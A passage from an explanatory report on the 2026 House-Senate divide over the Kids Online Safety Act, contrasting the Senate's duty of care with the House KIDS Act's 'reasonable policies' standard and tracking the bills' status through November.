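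The duty of care has also divided the House and Senate since then, as Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reported. The House put its version of KOSA into a larger bill, the KIDS Act, which also covers minors' use of AI chatbots. That version replaces the duty of care with a requirement that companies adopt and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address a list of harms. The list omits several of the mental health harms in the Senate bill. Companies could comply more easily, by showing that they have a policy and enforce it, and regulators would have less reason to question a product's design.

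The House passed the KIDS Act in 2026, and a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA that August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The chambers had still not agreed on a law by mid-November, when senators hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).
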